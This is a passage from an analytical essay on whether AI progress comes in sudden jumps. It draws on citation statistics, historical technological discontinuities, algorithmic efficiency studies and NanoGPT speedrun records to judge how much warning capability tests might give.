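The share of progress that comes from the largest advances depends heavily on how citations grow with size. If citations grow as size to the power k, a lognormal with spread σ in citations corresponds to a spread of σ/k in size, and a tail exponent of α in citations corresponds to kα in size. If an advance twice as large gets four times the citations, k is 2, and the top 1% of advances on the common curve account for about 4% of total progress, compared with 12% when k is 1. If an advance has to be four times as large to get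 twice the citations, k is 1/2, and the top 1% account for about 48%. We cannot tell from citation counts alone which value of k is right.

Hanson himself raised another objection when he updated the post. He suggested that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. The best paper of the year would then get about the same multiple of the average citation count whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next best, and every field would have the same curve. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before accepting the objection.

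It may be less surprising than Hanson suggests. Researchers have limited space for references and often cite the leading method whatever its margin over the runner-up. Still, if only rank mattered, Waltman and colleagues should not have found lasting differences between fields in how unevenly citations are spread. They suggest that these differences may reflect real variation in how unequal scientific impact is. But the most uneven fields tended to have low average counts and many uncited papers, so different citation habits could also explain them.

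In the comments on the Overcoming Bias post, one reader argued that companies keep their most important advances secret. Someone pointed out in reply that people who call machine learning lumpy usually cite published results, so published results should be enough to test the claim. This answer works for AlphaGo Zero, but not for any period in which companies withhold their main methods. Another reader suggested that progress might become lumpy only once AI can improve itself, in which case past citations would show nothing unusual. The reply was that treating AlphaGo Zero as evidence of this new lumpiness means claiming that AI has already reached such a threshold. That answers Yudkowsky's use of the example, but it doesn't rule out AI reaching a threshold later.

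The objection most relevant to warning time is that the argument for a sudden takeoff might hold even if AI progress is no lumpier than usual. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* raises this possibility, and also asks why Hanson treats citations as evidence against lumpiness when they are already so unequal. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson answered that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

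This supports his view that AI resembles other fields, but it doesn't show that ordinary advances are small enough to give warning. On the common curve, one paper in 100 has more than 7 times the average number of citations, and one in 10,000 more than 36 times. If the sizes of advances are similarly unequal, a field that publishes tens of thousands of papers a year should regularly produce a few advances dozens of times larger than average. We can't tell from citation counts whether any of these would be large enough to carry a model past a warning band.

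## Large and small steps in productivity and in past technologies

Production costs and performance records measure what a technology can do, and what it takes to do it, more directly than market values and citation counts do. They also show that a large new idea and a large jump in performance can come years apart.

### Rayon plants and oil refineries

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used thirty years of detailed cost data from DuPont's rayon plants to measure how much each source of improvement contributed to their efficiency. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gains. But a technical change can be a whole new process or a small adjustment to an old one, and only a new process is likely to produce a jump.

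Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, in which refiners split the large molecules of heavy oil into the smaller ones in petrol. The industry introduced nine successful cracking processes between 1913 and 1950. Enos divided technical progress into an alpha phase, from the invention of a process to its first commercial plant, and a beta phase, in which firms improved the process until a better one replaced it.

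For four of the processes, Enos calculated how much labour, fuel and raw material refiners needed to make enough petrol for a fixed amount of transport. In the table, 100 is the level at the first Houdry plants, which introduced chemical catalysts.

| Process | Labour | Fuel | Raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, when new (1913) | 1,190 | 993 | 209 |
| Burton, after improvement (1922) | 194 | 538 | 129 |
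| Tube and Tank, when new (1922) | 262 | 434 | 138 |
| Tube and Tank, after improvement (1938) | 94 | 310 | 80 |
| Houdry, when new (1938) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fluid, when new (1942) | 17 | 228 | 74 |
| Fluid, partly improved (1955) | 8.5 | 76 | 54 |

Refiners needed 140 times less labour in 1955 than in 1913. Improvements within the Burton, Tube and Tank and Fluid processes cut labour by factors of about 6, 2.8 and 2, which multiply to 34. Switches from one process to the next account for the remaining factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, improvements within processes account for about 72% of the labour saving, about 80% of the fuel saving and nearly all of the raw material saving. These shares may be too low because Enos had no figures for improvements to the Houdry process before 1942, so any gains from that period count towards the switch.

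New processes often started out worse than the old ones in some respects. The first Tube and Tank plants used 35% more labour than the improved Burton plants, and the first Houdry plants used 25% more raw material than the improved Tube and Tank plants. The Fluid process cut labour almost sixfold when it was introduced, but according to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was no more profitable in 1942 than existing processes. Its potential emerged through improvements over the next fifty years, none of them equal to the original idea. The labour figures would have shown a sudden jump, but anyone watching only profits would have had decades to notice how important the process was.

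Still, these figures don't show that the individual improvements were small. Enos's beta phase includes larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries and operators' growing skill. He compares only the start of the phase with its end, so a few big changes could have produced much of the gain.

### Yeast and mushrooms

Harberger (1998), in *A Vision of the Growth Process*, contrasted two pictures of how productivity grows across an economy. It can rise evenly, like a loaf with yeast, as it might when a technology like electricity improves every industry at once. Or unrelated improvements can raise it in scattered places, the way mushrooms pop up.

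A Harberger diagram shows whether growth is yeasty or mushroom-like. It ranks industries by their growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and adds up their contributions from the fastest to the slowest. The running total rises at a nearly constant rate if growth is yeasty, but if growth is mushroom-like, it rises steeply at first, then levels off or falls.

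Wirkierman summarises the mushroom pattern as one in which a small to modest fraction of industries can account for 100% of an economy's cost reduction, while the others include both winners and losers. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the 100% is a share of the net reduction, after cost increases are subtracted. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size. Three cut their costs by 4%, three cut them by 1%, one stays the same, and three become 1% more expensive. The top three then account for 100% of the net reduction, but only 80% of all the cuts. Harberger's shares are therefore not comparable with measures of how concentrated patents or citations are, since neither patents nor citations can be negative.

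Harberger found that cost reduction was concentrated in a small number of industries, according to Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio in *Yeast vs. Mushrooms*. Later findings are more mixed. Crafts and Woltjer made new estimates for the United States from 1899 to 1941 and found that productivity growth was spread broadly across sectors. They rejected the claim that four leading sectors had produced most of it. They also rejected a "yeast" process, in which one dominant technology drives broad growth, because the growth was consistent with many different sources of innovation. *Of Yeast and Mushrooms*, which compares seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003, found that investment was spread fairly evenly across industries but productivity growth was much more localised. After 1995, productivity growth became broader in the English-speaking countries and narrower in continental Europe.

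None of this shows the size of individual steps, because an industry can lead the ranking through one breakthrough or a thousand small changes. Data on firms come somewhat closer to measuring step size.

### Small improvements and bursts of new products

Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, couldn't observe innovations directly, so they inferred the sources of productivity growth from employment records for all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. When a firm uses a better product to take a market from a competitor, its workforce tends to grow sharply and the competitor's to shrink sharply. When a firm improves a product it already sells, its workforce changes much less. Small changes in employment were too common for most productivity growth to have come from firms taking markets from competitors.

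Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated that firms' improvements to their own products accounted for 59% of productivity growth in 1983–1993 and 73% in 2003–2013. The share from displacing competitors' products fell from 28% to 23%, and the share from entirely new products fell from 13% to 5%.

Their model also gives a size for each step. The researchers assumed that the ratio of a product's new quality to its old quality follows a power law, then chose the tail exponents that best reproduced total growth and the job data. The exponents for the three decades were 15.3, 11.1 and 17.4. With an exponent of 15.3, the average step improves quality by 7.5%, and only about one step in 40,000 doubles it. In practice that tail is thin, much thinner than those of citations or patent values. But the researchers did not test whether rare, much larger steps follow a different curve.

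Employment data may also hide large steps, because firms take time to hire and dismiss people. Garcia-Macia and colleagues checked this for manufacturing by calculating how many jobs each firm would have gained or lost if its employment had followed its productivity. Firms that grew less than threefold created 50% of new jobs in the actual data, but only 32% in the hypothetical data. But the main model already predicts fewer small changes than there really were, so it may exaggerate large steps in other ways.

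A study of French manufacturers found much lumpier change. *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2026) tracked the products of firms with at least 20 employees or €5 million in revenue during the 2010s, using a classification with about 4,500 product types. In an average year, about three-quarters of the firms added no products, while fewer than 5% of firms accounted for over 76% of all additions. The cosmetics maker Laboratoire Science & Nature, for example, sold only a handful of products for decades. Then it found a way to make skincare products from mineral-rich seawater, and its range grew several-fold in a short time.

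The number of products each firm added had a tail like a power law. Among firms that added any, the top 20% made 76% of the additions, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1.2. Berlingieri and colleagues still found this pattern when they used coarser product categories, left out firms belonging to business groups, or left out firms that had opened or acquired new plants. Firms also weren't just splitting one product into many codes, because a firm that added ten products earned about ten times as much from them as a firm that added one.

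These bursts were hard to predict from a firm's history. Firms that had added many products in one episode were no more likely than others to add many in the next. If research groups behaved similarly, their past records would be little help in predicting which group would produce the next large advance.

The American and French results can both be right because they measure different things. If an idea improves each product only slightly but applies to many products, the steps in quality have a thin tail while the number of products an idea applies to has a heavy one. The French study also found that most of the total growth in revenue came from products that firms already made, even though gaining and losing products explained 88% of the differences in growth between firms over five years.

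### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Performance records show jumps more directly than company data do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, looked for abrupt advances in past technologies to help judge how likely they are in AI. It compares records as different as bridge lengths and explosive power by asking how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain:

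jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the records. A record that stalls for a century and then catches up with its trend all at once does not count as a jump.

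The size of a jump, measured in years of progress on the earlier trend, depends heavily on which trend the researchers extend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that the power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years before nuclear weapons brought it to about 4,500. Extending the rounded pre-nuclear figures in a straight line makes the jump equal to about three million years of progress, while extending them along an exponential curve makes it about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' estimate is about 7,000 years.

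The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "moderate" if it was worth 10 to 100. They called it "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out. Ten events produced large robust jumps, and five more produced moderate robust ones. Another 48 events departed from the best guess at a trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy, short or irregular to make this remarkable.

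These events came from 37 trends according to the start of Grace's post, or 38 according to the project's main page. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. That share is probably much higher than in a random selection, because the project looked for jumps. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching online for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts therefore treats the counts as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. However, the researchers examined some trends over only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

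Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new records and 14% of total progress in the average trend. If these were also the largest steps, the shares would match either a lognormal with σ of about 1.1, close to the common curve for citations, or a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.9. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over very different trends and a jump measured in years isn't the same as a step's size. It also can't distinguish a lognormal tail from a power-law tail. Grace lists the full distribution of step sizes, including the small ones, as a question for future research.

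The next table shows how loosely the two measures of size are related.

| Jump | New record as a multiple of the old | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, power per weight (1945) | about 2,250 | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, speed across the Atlantic (1957) | about 35 | about 500 |
| *Great Eastern*, weight of the largest ship (1850s) | about 5 | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, speed (1919) | about 4 | 351 |
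| Paris Gun, height reached by a projectile (1910s) | about 25 | 227 |

The Paris Gun multiplied the altitude record by a factor five times as large as the factor by which the *Great Eastern* multiplied the weight of ships. But the gun's jump equaled fewer years of progress at the earlier rate, because altitude records had been rising faster. The multiple determines whether a jump clears a warning band, and the number of years shows how far the jump departed from the earlier trend.

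The ten-year cut-off can miss large jumps in AI, because the field moves so fast that two or three years of progress can be a very large gain in ability. The project's two AI records, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates in an image-recognition contest, showed no jump of more than ten years. In chess, the largest departure that Grace mentions was a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008. AlexNet was a few years ahead of an image-recognition trend that was itself only two years long. Studies of recent AI systems measure jumps in months.

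Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which that rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, had risen by 0.41 degrees a year for decades. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it from around 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, and progress afterwards averaged 5.7 degrees a year. Grace presents the association as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, testers who see a jump that stops short of a danger threshold should expect the next record sooner than the old trend implies.

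### Which jumps could people have seen coming?

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump that nobody could have predicted from the past record, since extending a chart of chemical explosives would not have shown a two-thousandfold gain in one step. Physics offered better evidence, because atomic nuclei store far more energy per kilogram than chemical bonds do, but scientists had only recently discovered fission. Grace points out that by the time anyone understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The bomb's chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so there was no series of slowly improving nuclear explosives to watch.

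Whether even this counts as a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made a given explosion cheaper to produce, though the evidence is weak. A government that tracked only cost would have missed the century's most important change in weapons.

The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, shows that the measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. It weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in their size. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years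 ahead of that curve.

The jump was only 11 to 13 years, but that was close to the maximum for a ship of any size, because little more than a decade remained before the fixed date at which the hyperbola goes to infinity. If size is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is that date and t is the current year, the trend reaches five times the record size after four-fifths of the remaining time, and a thousand times the record size only slightly later.

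The hyperbola was also a poor guide to ship sizes after the *Great Eastern*. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Someone who trusted the curve in 1855 would have been ready for the *Great Eastern*, but would then have expected far larger ships that never came. Choosing a trend that makes one jump unsurprising can therefore produce false alarms later.

The ship also shows that a record can lag behind what is already possible. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and it was built so large in large part because Brunel was convinced that such a ship was a good idea. Grace suggests that the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, may also have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted a weapon that sacrificed accuracy and payload for range. In such cases the warning sign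 is a decision to spend money, which a chart of past records doesn't include.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was different, because steady progress in the range of aeroplanes caused a jump in the speed of crossing. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across, and their speed had risen slowly for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving faster, but none could fly the required 1,600 miles or so. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing, in about 16 hours, they travelled around four times as fast as the fastest liner.

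The size of the jump depended on how long aeroplanes lacked the necessary range. If they were as fast as ships in 1903 and four times as fast in 1919, their speed relative to ships grew by about 9% a year. Had they reached the necessary range by 1909, the record would have risen by a factor of only about 1.7. Because they did not reach it until 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed entered the record in a single day.

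The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern more strictly. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Grace calculates that a missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the narrowest part of the Atlantic, while the record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, held by an aircraft. The first missile able to make the crossing therefore had to break the record by a wide margin. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

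Grace argues that someone following the trends could plausibly have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and anyone who knew the physics could calculate the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent. There were also public signs of progress in Germany's V-2 rockets, which reached 85 kilometres in 1942 and about 175 kilometres in 1944, both jumps in the altitude record. But the right trend is easier to pick out afterwards. An observer in 1945 would have had to choose rockets from among many technologies that might one day cross an ocean, and most promising trends stall before they matter.

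How much warning people get depends heavily on which quantity they watch. Suppose that officials in 1910 had wanted notice before anyone crossed the Atlantic at three times the speed of a liner, and had set an alarm for the first crossing at twice a liner's speed. Alcock and Brown would have passed both marks on the same flight, leaving no warning time. If the officials had instead set the alarm for an aeroplane range of, say, 800 miles, it would have gone off before any aircraft could make the crossing. An AI system may likewise fail a long task completely while it lacks one necessary skill, then score highly once it acquires that skill. Tests of the separate skills could give warning of such a jump even when scores on the full task do not.

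## How unequal the algorithmic advances within AI have been

A better algorithm trains an AI model to the same performance with fewer arithmetic operations. Researchers call this reduction factor the *compute-equivalent gain*, and it measures the size of an innovation without relying on money or citations. If a new method needs 10^18 operations to match what the old one achieved with 4 × 10^18, the gain is 4.

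Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this approach for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That figure combines the effects of every advance in those years, so the reduction could have come from one big idea or from dozens of small ones.

Gains from separate advances multiply, so their contributions should be compared on a log scale. An eightfold advance is three doublings and a twofold advance is one, so the eightfold advance provides 75% of their combined *log gain*.

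### The 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from the results of hundreds of past systems that total algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given performance about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the central estimate compounds to a factor of about 20,000, while the range runs from a factor of about 300 at the slow end to about 100 million at the fast end. The usual figure for 2012 to 2023 is 22,000.

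In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that figure from individual advances. They began with ablation experiments, swapping one component of a small Transformer for an older version and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most components changed the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and only a handful by a factor near or above 2.

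All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate effects would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the advances partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network at a time, raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

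The researchers trained each design at a range of sizes. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can use all the earlier text directly. As the training runs grew, the Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. Removing the Transformer's later refinements barely changed how fast its loss fell. The refinements therefore reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale, while the Transformer itself reduced it by a larger factor in larger runs.

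Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives most of the missing gain:

| Advance | Computation saved at 2023 budgets | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other advances included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is the switch from a 2020 rule for dividing up a training budget, named after Jared Kaplan, to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, untested small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference. They also cite Parker Whitfill's argument that selection bias inflated the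 22,000 by about a factor of ten.

### Why small tests understate some advances

An advance is *scale-dependent* if its size changes with the amount of computation. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how this works, where C is the number of operations in a training run:

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

early Transformer loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. With 10^16 operations, the Transformer gets to within 2.82 of that floor. Setting the LSTM's curve to the same value and solving for C gives about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, so the Transformer's advantage is a factor of 14. The same calculation gives about 130 for a Transformer run of 10^19 operations and 1,300 for one of 10^22. Each thousandfold increase in the size of the run multiplies the advantage by almost ten. (The 1,300 combines the first two rows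 of the table, because these runs already balanced size and data well.)

The Chinchilla rule is an even clearer case. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, it saves only about 1% of the computation in a run of 10^19 operations. It reduces the computation by a factor of 3.4 at 10^22 and, if the formula holds that far, by a factor of 46 at 10^25. A laboratory that compared the two rules only in small runs would have seen no reason to switch. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might perform worse in small runs and better in large ones.

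The large numbers are uncertain because they come from small experiments. The biggest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by nearly five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent advances still provided most of the gain in every version. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than its curve suggests.

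How much warning a scale-dependent advance leaves depends on how developers use it. The Transformer improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, the year it was introduced, and its advantage grew as budgets did. The compute used for notable models has increased about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at that pace, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any new ideas. One very large innovation can therefore look like years of smooth progress.

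If a developer tries an idea in small runs, finds a modest benefit and then uses it in a run thousands of times larger, most of the gain arrives in a single model. Testers who used the small runs to predict that model's capability would underestimate it, even without abilities that appear abruptly as models grow.

Scale dependence also limits jumps in capability, because a developer without enough computation cannot get the full benefit of a better algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computation to exploit them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms, for instance from AI systems that do AI research, would raise capability only a limited amount until the developer acquired more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale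 dependence as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict how large future progress will be.

### Gains in other algorithms

The value of a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. Suppose one method of sorting a list of n items takes n² steps and a better one takes n × log₂(n). The better method is about 100 times faster for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

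*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveyed progress across many families of algorithms, each a group of methods for the same kind of problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in radically new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

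These figures show that progress is very unequal between problems, but each describes a family's total improvement, which may have come in one step or many. Hernandez and Brown quote an earlier review by Katja Grace, which covered fields including chess, Go and physics simulation and found that improvements tended to be incremental, forming fairly smooth curves over years. Grace warned that the sample probably favoured problems where progress was fast and well measured.

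### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a much longer list of individual steps. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists each record with its date and a description. Between May 2024 and October 2025, 41 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 2.345 minutes.

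The next table gives the sizes of the 40 steps between those records. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, so the calculation compares record 22 with their re-timed version of record 21.

| | All 40 steps | First 20 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median step | 1.03× | 1.09× | 1.01× |
| Largest step | 1.47× | 1.47× | 1.04× |
| Combined gain | 19.7× | 15.3× | 1.29× |
| Share of log gain from the largest tenth of steps | 46% | 27% | 26% |

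The four largest steps account for 46% of the log gain and the five largest for 54%, similar to the common curve for citations, where the top tenth of papers receive 44%. Much of this apparent inequality comes from pooling an early period of large steps with a later period of small ones. All five of the largest steps came among the first 12 records, when contestants were still adding well-known improvements to a plain starting point. Within either half of the list, the top tenth of steps account for only about 27% of that half's gain.

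Newer records continue the later pattern. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed 77 records up to March 2026, when the combined gain had reached 31 times. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students at Yale cut the time by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds in May, a gain of less than 1%. A second analysis by METR (2026), from July, found that progress had been fairly regular over the previous year. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, though METR considers this very uncertain.

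An idea's originality was a poor guide to the size of the gain it produced. METR used an AI model to help sort the records by the depth of their ideas, and found that shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold gain out of the 31-fold total, or nearly 90% on a log scale. One of the largest steps, a factor of 1.43, came mainly from adopting a newly released software tool. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, gave a factor of only 1.26 when it first appeared, but developers later used it in much larger models, such as Kimi K2.

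A single record can also combine several innovations, and the largest step combined four changes to the model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* splits later records into 16 innovations and roughly estimates that each saved 0.5 to 4 seconds. By these estimates, the largest saved less than three times as much as the median. The list also leaves out failures. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. Counting such attempts as steps of zero would make the distribution of ideas more unequal than the distribution of records.

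One record can combine many improvements into a very large jump. The speedrun has a second track for a larger model, where the first new record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a factor of 12. The organiser had scaled up the program from the first track, which already contained months of accumulated improvements, so no single idea was responsible. None of the next six records on the second track gained more than 5%.

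### What these samples say about the tail

Nothing in the speedrun records suggests that an advance as large as the Transformer could happen. A speedrun training run takes on the order of 10^18 operations. At that scale, the curves from Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 60 times, nearly twice the combined gain from every speedrun record up to May 2026.

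The chance of such a step depends on the assumed tail. A lognormal fitted to the 40 log gains has a σ of about 1.45 and would produce a 60-fold step about once in 3,000 records. It slightly overstates the inequality at the top, since it implies that the largest tenth of steps hold 57% of the log gain. The Hill estimator, applied to the nine steps larger than 1.09, gives a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.2, which would produce a 60-fold step about once in 400 records. But nine values are far too few to estimate the exponent precisely. Its 95% range is 0.4 to 2.0, so the frequency of such a step could be anywhere from one in 20 records to one in 9,000.

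More speedrun records might not help, because the Transformer may belong to a different population of advances, like the rare novel kind of co-invention. The speedrun's rules fix the training text and target loss, and contestants refine a Transformer instead of inventing a replacement. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found no clearly scale-dependent advance among the records.

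The sample of Gundlach and colleagues includes one such replacement, the Transformer, but no other advance of that size. They also chose advances that had already proved important, so their sample doesn't show how many promising designs failed. Their results support the view that advances are very unequal at large scale, but don't favour either a lognormal or a power law. Similar contests could at least show whether the pattern of small steps is general. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* introduces one for models that make predictions from tables of data, where the record is already 81 times faster than the starting point.

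## How separate innovations add up to jumps in capability

AI testers usually score a new model that combines many innovations, so they rarely see the effect of a single one. A heavy tail in the sizes of innovations can shrink, vanish or grow when they are combined and the model is scored on some scale. The evidence from patents, papers and algorithms therefore doesn't apply directly to jumps in capability.

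### From dollars to doublings

Patent values are in dollars, but researchers usually measure AI capability on logarithmic scales. They count doublings in the length of the tasks a model can complete, or in the computation an algorithm saves. To compare percentage scores, they may use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, as Erdil and Sevilla (2023) do in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*.

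Suppose that the value of an invention follows a power law with a minimum of 1, and let D be its logarithm in base 2, the number of doublings. Then

P(D > d) = 2^(−αd)

This is an exponential distribution, so the tail exponent α now sets the average step, 1/(α ln 2) doublings, rather than how heavy the tail is. With α = 1, at the upper end of the estimates for financial returns from patents, the average step is 1.4 doublings, and one step in 8 exceeds three doublings. With α = 3, as for many citation counts, the average is 0.5 doublings, and one step in 512 exceeds three.

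Changing the scale doesn't change whether a jump clears a warning band. A band from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks is three doublings wide, and a jump from 50 minutes to nine hours clears it whether we measure in hours or doublings. But using an exponent from one scale on the other can give very wrong results. If an exponent of 1 applied to task length, one in 512 of the jumps larger than a single doubling would also exceed ten doublings. Mistakenly applying it to the number of doublings would give one in ten.

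A power-law tail in dollar values is therefore evidence that some jumps may be large, but not that jumps are heavy-tailed on a logarithmic scale. Logarithmic gains can still be heavy-tailed, and those in the NanoGPT speedrun may be, though there were too few large steps to be sure. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) uses "log-Pareto" for a quantity whose logarithm follows a power law, which gives it a far heavier tail than any ordinary power law. There is less evidence from algorithms than from patents, but it is on the logarithmic scale relevant here.

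### How far large steps average out

A result about companies helps show when many independent steps add up to smooth progress. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) asked whether changes in single firms could cause fluctuations in a whole economy. If a million equally large firms each independently grew or shrank by about 12% a year, most of the changes would cancel out. Total output would vary by only 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%, compared with actual fluctuations of around 1%.

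But the sizes of American firms follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the largest firms can individually affect the whole economy. Gabaix calculated a variation of 0.63% using the actual sizes of firms in 2008. Shocks to the 100 largest firms appeared to explain about a third of the variation in American economic growth.

If the sizes of N innovations follow a power law with tail exponent α, the largest is typically about N^(1/α) times the minimum size. When α is above 1, the total grows roughly in proportion to N, so the largest innovation's share of the total shrinks as N^(−(1−1/α)). Fluctuations in the total, relative to its average, shrink at the same rate when α is between 1 and 2, and as N^(−1/2), the usual rate for averages, when α is above 2.

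| Tail exponent α | Relative fluctuation with 1,000 innovations | With 1,000,000 innovations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 10% |

These figures are rough because the rules leave out a constant that depends on α. Gabaix found that fluctuations shrink as 1/ln N at α = 1, so going from 1,000 innovations to a million only halves them. When α is below 1, adding innovations doesn't smooth the total at all. With α = 0.7, Silverberg and Verspagen's estimate for financial returns, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest innovation's contribution, however many innovations there are.

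A lognormal has a finite variance, so the fluctuation in the total of N innovations, relative to its mean, shrinks as N^(−1/2), but it can start very high. For a single innovation, the standard deviation is √(e^(σ²) − 1) times the mean, which is 1.3 times for σ = 1 and 7.3 times for σ = 2. With 1,000 innovations, the total therefore fluctuates by about 4% for σ = 1 and 23% for σ = 2. A widely spread lognormal can produce very uneven progress in a field of ordinary size, even though a million innovations would reduce the fluctuation for σ = 2 to 0.7%.

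*The role of granularity in the variance and tail probability* (Arata, 2020) found that the size of the largest firm also determines the chance of an extreme swing in output. Similarly, when innovations are heavy-tailed, an exceptionally good year is more likely to come from one enormous advance than from many fairly large ones.

Warning time depends on how many innovations separate one record from the next, which may be far fewer than a field produces in a year. With only 20 innovations, the same rules give fluctuations of about 22% at α = 3 and 37% at α = 1.5. The averaging also assumes that innovations are independent, but more computation can raise the value of every scale-dependent advance at once, and having more innovations wouldn't average out that shared effect.

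### Searching for the best idea so far

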